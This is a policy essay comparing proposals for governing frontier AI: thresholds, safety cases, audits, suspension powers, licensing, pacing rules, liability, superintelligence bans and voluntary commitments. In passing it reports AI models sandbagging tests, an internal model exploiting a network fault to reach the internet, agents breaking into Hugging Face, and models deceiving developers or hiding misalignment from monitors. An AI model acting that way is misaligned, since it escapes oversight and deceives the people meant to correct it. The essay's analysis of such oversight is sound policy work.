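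Capability thresholds are closer to the real concern than compute thresholds. They impose extra duties when tests find a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. But a model can be tested only once it exists, and the tests may miss dangerous abilities. A regulator can use compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which safeguards to require. Capability thresholds are also hard to write. In a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) criticises it for leaving open how to measure capabilities, where to set the limits and who should do the assessing.

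Mehta suggests multiplying a model's compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach, meaning how many systems and people it can affect. If the model in the example scored 0.5 on autonomy and 0.2 on reach, its 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 3.6 × 10²⁴. Companies would have a reason to isolate their models, because isolation lowers the score. Mehta sets a minimum for reach, because otherwise a very capable model in an isolated laboratory would look almost harmless. Both factors are matters of judgment, so the index loses much of the objectivity that makes compute attractive as a measure. The Carnegie Endowment would apply the rules to large developers instead of individual models, so the threshold would not have to change every time training methods improve.

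### From training to release

During training, the company would have to protect the model's weights from theft and keep the model from escaping. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that large developers maintain a security programme that also covers insiders, stage attacks on their own defences, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they find. An agency that reads only the company's policies can miss a badly configured network. Lorica (2026) reports in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that an internal OpenAI model used such a fault in September to gain limited internet access. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation but considers security rules the least controversial of the current proposals.

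The next rule applies before the company uses the model internally, for instance to write its successor's code. The company would have to show that the model is unlikely to sabotage this work or escape. The regulator, or someone acting for it, would need access to the unreleased model. Lorica supports the idea in principle but asks who would set the criteria, and doubts that a company's own assessment is enough. Models can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, suggests training a model further on the tested tasks to reveal any hidden ability.

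A regulator could require a company to submit a safety case before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that customers cannot use the model to make a biological weapon. The company could support this by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that filters reliably block dangerous answers. The regulator would then look for gaps, such as a filter that works only in English. To address loss of control, the company can at first argue that the model is not capable enough to escape. Once that is no longer true, it has the much harder task of showing that its safeguards would hold against a model that is trying to defeat them.

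An outside audit is meant to make the company's evidence more trustworthy. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, use the most capable models and question the staff. They would then publish a review saying whether they agree with the company's risk assessment. The amount of access matters a great deal. On Mehta's provisional scale, an hour of testing counts in full if the evaluator can inspect the model's internals, but as only 0.2 hours if the evaluator has ordinary customer access, so 1,000 hours of testing with customer access count as 200.

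Audits are unreliable when the auditor depends on the company being audited. Lorica points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage securities received top grades. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. Anthropic suggests that the government rate the evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign good ones to companies at random.

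### Incident reports and the power to suspend

Once the model is in use, the company would have to report serious incidents. Anthropic's framework allows 15 days from discovery, so incidents the company doesn't notice would go unreported. It covers the theft of weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, unless a test was meant to provoke the deception. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would not count as loss of control under this definition, although the company might have to report it under another heading.

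ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from an American advocacy group, would require developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their research, and to report any material change within four business days. This would help a regulator worried about acceleration, because a company could automate most of its research without having a reportable accident.

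The last rule lets the government suspend the model. American officials found a way to do this in June 2026 without an AI law. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before Anthropic could provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut the models down for everyone, and they stayed offline for 18 days. The order came after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, but Anthropic said the order did not specify the security concern.

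Rasser therefore argues for creating an agency with a standard review process and proportionate emergency powers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, raises a similar problem about Executive Order 14409, under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts the need for review, but wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review and how long it may take, as it has long done for encryption exports. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that without such limits, officials could punish a company for the political views its models express.

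Suspending a model works only if someone still controls it. A suspension can stop a service running on the company's servers, but it does not affect weights that people have already downloaded or a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

### Licensing

Under a licensing regime, a company needs the regulator's approval before it can proceed, so it has to prove its case. The 2023 proposals combined licensing with safety standards that the regulator would update quickly. They also included disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection so that the regulator could see what developers were doing.

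An article in Lawfare, a magazine on law and national security, identifies three stages at which a government could require a licence: assembling a large computing cluster, training a model and deploying it. The company in the example might need one licence for its 10,000 chips, another for the 104-day run and a third to sell the model. Requiring a licence early can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but the regulator must decide knowing little about what the model will do. At deployment the regulator can examine test results, but the company may already have used the model internally for months.

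Licences can fail even in industries that regulators understand well. Voeneky and Schmidt (2022), in *Fostering the Common Good*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and to the diesel cars whose makers cheated on emissions tests, both of which had passed official checks. AI companies know far more about a product than the officials who would license it.

Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raises two further objections to licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that a single body could deal with every risk of such a general technology. He also thinks a licensing body would hold too much power and face political pressure from the industry and its opponents. Limiting the licence to, say, biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would answer much of the first objection but not the second, since officials could still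 decide which companies may compete.

American licensing rules might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think restricting the open release of models, or customers' access to them, would be a prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking). American courts rarely accept such restraints. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A rule about securing or transferring weights would then be easier to defend than a rule about publishing research.

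### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill based on its June framework. The framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company in the example meets the compute threshold, but it would be exempt if it earned $300 million and spent $700 million on research, however dangerous its model. The financial test exempts universities and small companies, but it would also miss a start-up that catches up cheaply. Anthropic wants the government to review the criteria at least once a year.

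Under the bill summarized in the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each company. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

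An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The framework's 15-day deadline applies to the developer's own incident reports. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes the assessment, so a warning sign early in a long review could take weeks to reach the government.

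To halt a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC. The draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The judge could halt a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. These limits would prevent a repeat of the June shutdown, which required only a letter from an official.

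The limits also make the draft much less precautionary than a licence, because the government would have to show that the danger is near, rather than the applicant having to show that the model is safe. An AI system that gradually became harder to control might not count as an imminent risk until it was too late to stop it. The framework was more open to precaution, since one of its options let an agency seek a halt to further releases simply because there had been no proper independent evaluation. It also listed a fourth risk, automated AI research, which is not among the draft's grounds for blocking a model.

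The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In its framework, Anthropic had opposed this unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the House bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and that senators from both parties have drafted their own bill.

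Bills like these usually need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" could win majorities that large.

### Rules that slow development

The rules described so far concern whether a particular model is safe. Pacing rules slow the growth of AI capabilities in general, to give safety research more time. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project then published four options for pacing in August 2026. The project would have the government start with the simplest option and move to the more demanding ones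 as it learned how to run them.

Under a pause, companies would have to use all their compute for external inference, which means running existing models for paying customers. They could keep earning money but could not train anything new. Auditors would have to check that no compute goes to research. Companies could prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project therefore sees the pause as a stopgap.

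**Compute floors.** The AI Futures Project proposes requiring a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable. Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, the company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work, apart from approved exceptions. If it used the safety compute to improve its models, its competitors could then copy the research. But too much openness would discourage the company from testing its best methods, so the project would start the safety research floor at about 5 percent and raise it later.

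A company could get around the floors by serving its models to a friendly outside firm, having that firm use them to produce training data, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

The floors also become less effective as companies acquire more chips. Gan's scenario assumes that a company normally spends half its compute on capability research, so a limit of 5 percent would be a tenfold cut. If total compute doubles every six months, 5 percent of it will equal the original half after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project also admits that most of the delay from floors comes while models are still relatively weak, although a slowdown would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can help more with safety research.

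A lag rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to tell from a model's activity whether it was helping with research. The lag would have little effect if progress were slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one, but a large effect if AI were rapidly improving itself. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to object. The lag would also give the public time to use a model before it helps build its successor. Lorica is unconvinced by this kind of delay, because ordinary customers may never discover what a model does with access to a company's research tools and training systems.

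The AI Futures Project thinks a cap on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover would be the best option if the government could run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to such a takeover. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. If three assessors with equal weight put the risk for a month at 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, the average would be about 1.2 percent, which is over that limit, and the company would have to slow down or add safeguards.

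Under a limit of 1 percent a month for each company, the total risk grows quickly. If every company stays exactly at the limit and the risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where *n* is the number of months times the number of companies.

| Duration | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| **12 months** | 11% | 30% |
| **18 months** | 17% | 42% |
| **30 months** | 26% | 60% |

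In its own example, which has three companies, the AI Futures Project assumes a 75 percent chance of takeover if they go at full speed, and hopes the cap could reduce this to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. As the table shows, the same monthly cap allows more total risk over a longer schedule, so the cap has to fall if the work takes longer. A cap of 1 percent a month is very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that per hour.

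A risk cap rewards safety directly. A company could keep going by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, while neither step would count under a compute floor. But nobody can measure risk the way an auditor can measure compute. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use the assessors' judgments against a company it disliked. Existing outside reviews, such as a risk report by the non-profit evaluator METR, do not give numerical estimates of risk.

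The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing around the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all favour an immediate moderate trial so that auditors and officials can practise.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a less detailed proposal in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It has three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Gan notes that Amodei thinks slower progress could give safety research an extra year or two. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally and has begun to give METR's researchers access similar to that of its employees, which lets outsiders see the danger but does not slow AI progress.

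The second step requires rival developers to act together. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had already described one way they could. When a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain research and the other developers, once notified, would pause related work. They would resume only after analysing the problem and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Such an arrangement may raise competition law questions, and a company that refused to take part could gain an advantage over the others.

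### Liability, insurance and financial guarantees

A government can also make companies liable for the harm they cause, which makes dangerous conduct expensive but lets each company choose its own safeguards. The regulator then does not need to know which safeguards work best. Arbel and colleagues doubt that liability is enough for AI, because courts are slow and the harm may be hard to trace to anyone. For example, if a business adapts a model and an accident follows, the court has to decide whether the business or the developer was at fault. Voeneky and Schmidt add that companies tend to weigh a small, uncertain chance of a lawsuit against large and immediate profits, and may avoid paying through settlements or bankruptcy.

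Ordinary liability cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, judge or pay. Even if a court could still award damages, the company would not have enough money to pay them. Posner puts the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion, so a 1 percent chance of it has an expected cost of at least $6 trillion. A company worth $2 trillion can lose at most its whole value, so its owners' expected loss from the same chance is no more than $20 billion, or one three-hundredth of the expected harm.

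Compulsory insurance makes the company pay in advance through its premiums. An insurer might inspect the company and charge it less if its safeguards are better. But insurers normally calculate premiums from past losses, and Lorica doubts that a market could work for risks that are hard to measure and have little history. No insurer could pay for extinction, so none has a financial reason to charge for that part of the risk. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* concludes that only licensing, testing and a power to stop the work can prevent a harm that nobody can pay for afterwards.

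Voeneky and Schmidt propose a financial guarantee to supplement permits and liability. Before a high-risk AI product enters the market, its developer would pay a sum into a fund, and a commission of independent experts would help set the amount by assessing the risk. The company could not avoid paying by going bankrupt, because the fund would already hold the money. The threat of losing the deposit deters extinction no better than the threat of a lawsuit, because no one would be alive to bear the loss. The size of the deposit can still influence the company, because tying up money is expensive and a safer design would require a smaller deposit. This depends on the experts being able to estimate the risk. The guarantee would also not cover a model that the company keeps for its own research, because payment is due only at market entry.

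## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it can be shown safe

Licences, safety cases and most pacing rules let a company continue once it meets a condition. Supporters of prohibition think no regulator could set the right condition for superintelligence, because nobody knows how to make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, give the best-known version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone built a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth would die.

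### Why a licence would not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI model to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food and had many children, but their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, an AI might end up with goals only loosely related to what its training rewarded. A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, simply by using up the resources they need to live.

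The second part of the argument is that developers may not be able to recover from the first failure. They can test their safety methods only on models too weak to escape, but the methods have to work on the first model strong enough to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

A regulator would have to judge from the outside whether the methods had worked. A bridge inspector relies on a well-tested theory of structures, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The model might also detect the inspection and behave well during it. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rob Wiblin says that without a slowdown, companies will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that are "misaligned but completely capable of hiding that fact". Under a ban, officials would only have to find out whether a company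 was building a superintelligence, not whether it was safe.

Many people who reject the book's conclusion accept that no proven method exists. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further by inferring near-certain death, because an AI with slightly wrong goals might still be tolerable or correctable. But people can support a ban without that inference. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two AI company employees who back the same bill for different reasons. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take the gamble.

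Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity could not recover from the first failure is weaker if AI improves gradually. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused a serious incident, but people could still stop them, and developers can learn from such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that these lessons help only if a much stronger model fails in the same way as a weak one.

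### What each proposal would stop and what would lift it

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the two best-known public appeals. In a March 2023 letter, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and thousands of others asked AI companies to stop for at least six months training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition, and its signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

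Two more detailed proposals followed. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). The House bill combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

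| Proposal | What it would stop | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| **2023 letter** | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The end of the pause, after six months or more |
| **2025 Statement** | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| **MIRI's draft treaty** | Training above a compute limit, and research that leads towards superintelligence | AI development being able to proceed without the danger |
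| **Sanders and Casar's pause** | Training or modifying advanced models, and deploying unreleased ones | A fully staffed federal AI department with safety rules in place |
| **Sanders and Casar's ban** | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Only a new law, since the ban is permanent |

The letter's signatories wanted companies to use the six-month pause to agree on safety rules, but the pause would have ended on schedule even if they failed. The Statement sets no end date for its ban, which would last until there was both a scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe and public support for it. Scientists might reach that consensus while the public still refused superintelligence, perhaps for fear of losing work or political power. The Statement also does not specify who would decide that a consensus existed, so a few dissenting experts might keep the ban in place permanently.

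The pause proposed in Congress would end once an administrative condition is met. A president who opposed the pause could end it quickly by appointing a compliant secretary and issuing weak rules. A president who supported it could prolong it by leaving posts in the new Department of Artificial Intelligence empty. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced models and get approval before deploying them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar are therefore proposing to license advanced AI in general and to ban only superintelligence unconditionally.

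Sanders and Casar's bill would set a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the penalty applies to certain company decision-makers and outside individuals who break the law recklessly. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. A prosecutor could bring these charges as soon as someone started a forbidden training run.

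The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, this power would be useless, because the system would already be able to resist. In that case, the bill could help prevent extinction only by stopping development earlier, through the pause and the rules on weaker models.

The British non-profit campaign group ControlAI drafted a private member's bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills of this type very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes.

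### Could anyone ever show that superintelligence is safe?

A ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe may last forever. Even ordinary software rarely comes with a proof that it is harmless, and "safe" is much harder to specify for a system that acts across the whole economy. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) objects that banning more capable AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families.

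Supporters reply that if nobody can show that a superintelligence would spare humanity, nobody should build one. They can also ask for less than proof, since the Statement requires a scientific consensus, which has been enough for people to fly and take vaccines. Casar, who also hopes for medical breakthroughs, points out that the bill would not pause all AI. The only benefits at stake are therefore those that require superintelligence or the advanced models the bill would pause.

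A more practical difficulty is that researchers may need capable models to learn how to make such models safe. MIRI's treaty would leave existing models available, but the pause in the House bill covers modification and fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model). Safety researchers use fine-tuning to remove dangerous behaviour or reveal hidden abilities. Without an exemption for this work, the pause would delay some of the evidence that could justify ending it.

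### What a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover

The Standard reports that the House bill generally counts a model as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust every year. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and by mid-2025 it had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵.

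Companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train their newest models. If the largest training runs have kept doubling every six months since GPT-4's release, the trend Gan describes, they would now use nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations, almost 400 times the threshold. The pause would therefore also cover models far less advanced than the newest ones. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, yet a hospital that wanted to fine-tune it on medical records would apparently have to wait for the new department.

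The threshold would still miss some strong models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but V3 beat Meta's model on most of DeepSeek's own tests.

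In its yearly adjustment, the department would have to raise the figure to exempt old and harmless models, but lower it to cover efficient new ones. A competing Senate bill, S. 2938, starts at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the unofficial summary on Congress Docket. That threshold would exempt all three of these models, though probably not current frontier models.

If better methods halve every year the compute needed for a given ability, a limit of 10²⁵ has to fall to about 10²² within ten years to keep that ability out of reach. This is a serious objection to any ban that only limits compute. To address it, MIRI's researchers would also prohibit the research that produces such improvements. They think their treaty would have been sufficient when they wrote it, but concede that better methods could weaken it.

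### Defining superintelligence in law

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. In the summary they issued on 3 September, it included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet that description. By 23 September, the sponsors' announcement, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The new wording is less likely to cover existing products, but it leaves open which domains count and which humans to compare with, such as whether an AI must be better at law than the average adult or than a good barrister.

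The definition also covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This is the danger the bill is meant to address, but a test could confirm that a system has this ability only by predicting its behaviour or letting it try. Arms control inspectors have an easier task because they look for things they can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or missiles that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, rather than judging whether a state has a weapon that could end civilisation.

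The bill comes closer to this approach by banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Evaluators can test for each before a catastrophe. But models have already deceived people in experiments, so a strict reading could ban products already on the market, and a lenient one would need a limit on how much deception to allow.

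Rules against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves the process that makes AI, have the same problem. Lorica asks whether a company would break such a rule by letting a coding agent improve its training software, or run experiments and choose the best results. Programmers already use AI for much of this work. A workable rule might limit how much research an AI may do without human approval, but officials would then have to inspect the company's daily work.

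Supporters can reply that legislatures often pass a general prohibition and let an agency write the details. This reply works well for licences and fines but less well for prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids. A bill could reduce this risk by reserving prison for people who exceed a published compute limit or defy a direct order to stop.

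Lawmakers could also avoid having to define superintelligence by restricting something easier to recognise, such as the construction of data centres. *S. 4214* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. However, companies could go on training models in the data centres they already have.

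Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan after the next shocking AI incident, when many legislators who know little about the subject will want to act quickly. He therefore urges people to draft good legislation now. Sanders and Casar's trouble with one definition supports this advice.

### How far monitoring would have to go

MIRI's proposed treaty would depend on a coalition led by the United States and China. Because the two governments do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Inspectors would need to check use because the same chips that run a commercial service can also train a forbidden model.

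At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² in a year, so only about 800 such chips could reach 10²⁵ in that time. Inspectors would therefore have to find installations of that size as well as giant data centres, which are hard to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a far lower limit, under which nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight chips of this kind would need about a century to reach 10²⁵ operations. But if the compute needed for the same ability fell to 10²², they would need only about five weeks.

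The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as research into ways to train large models on scattered, unregistered chips. Inspectors can find chips using factory records and electricity bills, but a new training method may be known to only a few people, so governments would have to monitor researchers as well as hardware.

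Yudkowsky and Soares accept that governments might have to bomb a data centre in a country that refused to stop. If that country had nuclear weapons, enforcement could itself cause a catastrophe. Supporters can answer that open inspections make such a confrontation less likely by letting each side see that the other is complying. Some politicians want to begin with a more limited agreement. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, called in September for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". The same week, President Trump described superintelligence as a race whose winner "wins", whereas MIRI's treaty would require the United States to stop racing.

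## The case for ethical guidelines and voluntary commitments

Supporters see ethical guidelines and voluntary commitments as the quickest way to reduce extinction risk because they need only the consent of the people who build AI. MIRI's treaty would need the agreement of the United States and China, and Sanders and Casar's ban would need an act of Congress. Some supporters also think guidelines and commitments work better than law while researchers still disagree about which safeguards are useful.

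### From broad principles to specific promises

In January 2017 AI researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on 23 principles. Most of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern topics such as research funding, privacy and shared prosperity, but the last five concern longer-term issues. Principle 21 covers the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and calls for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself. California's legislature later took up a resolution that recites the principles (available on LegiScan), but such a resolution creates no duties for developers.

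Governments then adopted principles of their own. The OECD's principles, adopted in May 2019, call for AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways, which comes close to the problem of loss of control. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI. Under it, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not as a rule leave life-and-death decisions to AI. Neither text deals specifically with extinction.

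In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, the leading companies' first joint promises to the US government. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group that September. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outside experts test new models before release. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments target models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they excluded products already on sale, such as GPT-4. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises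 until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations each committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, in AGORA, a database of AI policies, 2024). They also committed to saying in advance which risks they would find intolerable and what they would do about them.

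### How a frontier safety framework works

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The steps below follow the Seoul text, but the figures are invented.

The company first sets a threshold. It judges it intolerable to release a model that at least doubles a novice's chance of writing a workable plan for such a weapon, unless safeguards remove the danger.

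The company then tests the model. It recruits 200 people with no training in biology. All of them can use the internet, and half can also use the model with its safeguards switched off. In the group with the model, 35 people write a workable plan, compared with 20 in the group without it. The model has raised the success rate by a factor of 1.75, which is below the threshold. But with groups of this size, the true factor could plausibly be between 1.1 and 2.8. The company cannot rule out that the model crosses the threshold, so a cautious company treats it as if it did. Several developers reasoned this way in 2025 when they added safeguards to new models.

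In the third step, the company adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers. It also tightens security around the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filter. Specialists then try to get past the filter. If they fail, and novices using the protected model do no better than those with only the internet, the company can conclude that the remaining risk is below the threshold and release the model.

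If the specialists get past the filter, the company has to hold the model back until it has a better filter. If the weights are not secure, it may also have to stop training, since someone could steal the model before its release. The Seoul signatories promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

The same steps apply to loss of control. A company might set its threshold at the point where a model can do the work of the company's own researchers unsupervised. Each step is harder, though, because the model itself may work against the test and the safeguards.

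The company chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Shared thresholds would limit this freedom, and 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop them, the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But less than two years later, at the New Delhi summit, 86 countries signed a declaration with no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*.

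### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

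Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. In the first, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. In the third, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. In the fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

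Suppose a test agent leaves its isolated network. The monitoring should raise an alarm. If it does not, the internal team should find the fault, and if the team misses it, the auditor should find it. The directors must then have the fault repaired.

The Accord covers the period before release because its first layer applies during training. But it has no capability thresholds and no promise to stop. Business Standard notes that it also has no common auditor or test method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

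| | Who agreed | Main promise | If a model is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House, 2023** | Seven companies, then eight more | Test new models before release and protect their weights | No stated rule |
| **Seoul, 2024** | Sixteen organisations, with more added later | Publish thresholds and safeguards for severe risks | Do not develop or deploy it |
| **Accord, 2026** | Six companies | Monitor models, with checks by an internal team, an outside auditor and the board | Fix the problem |

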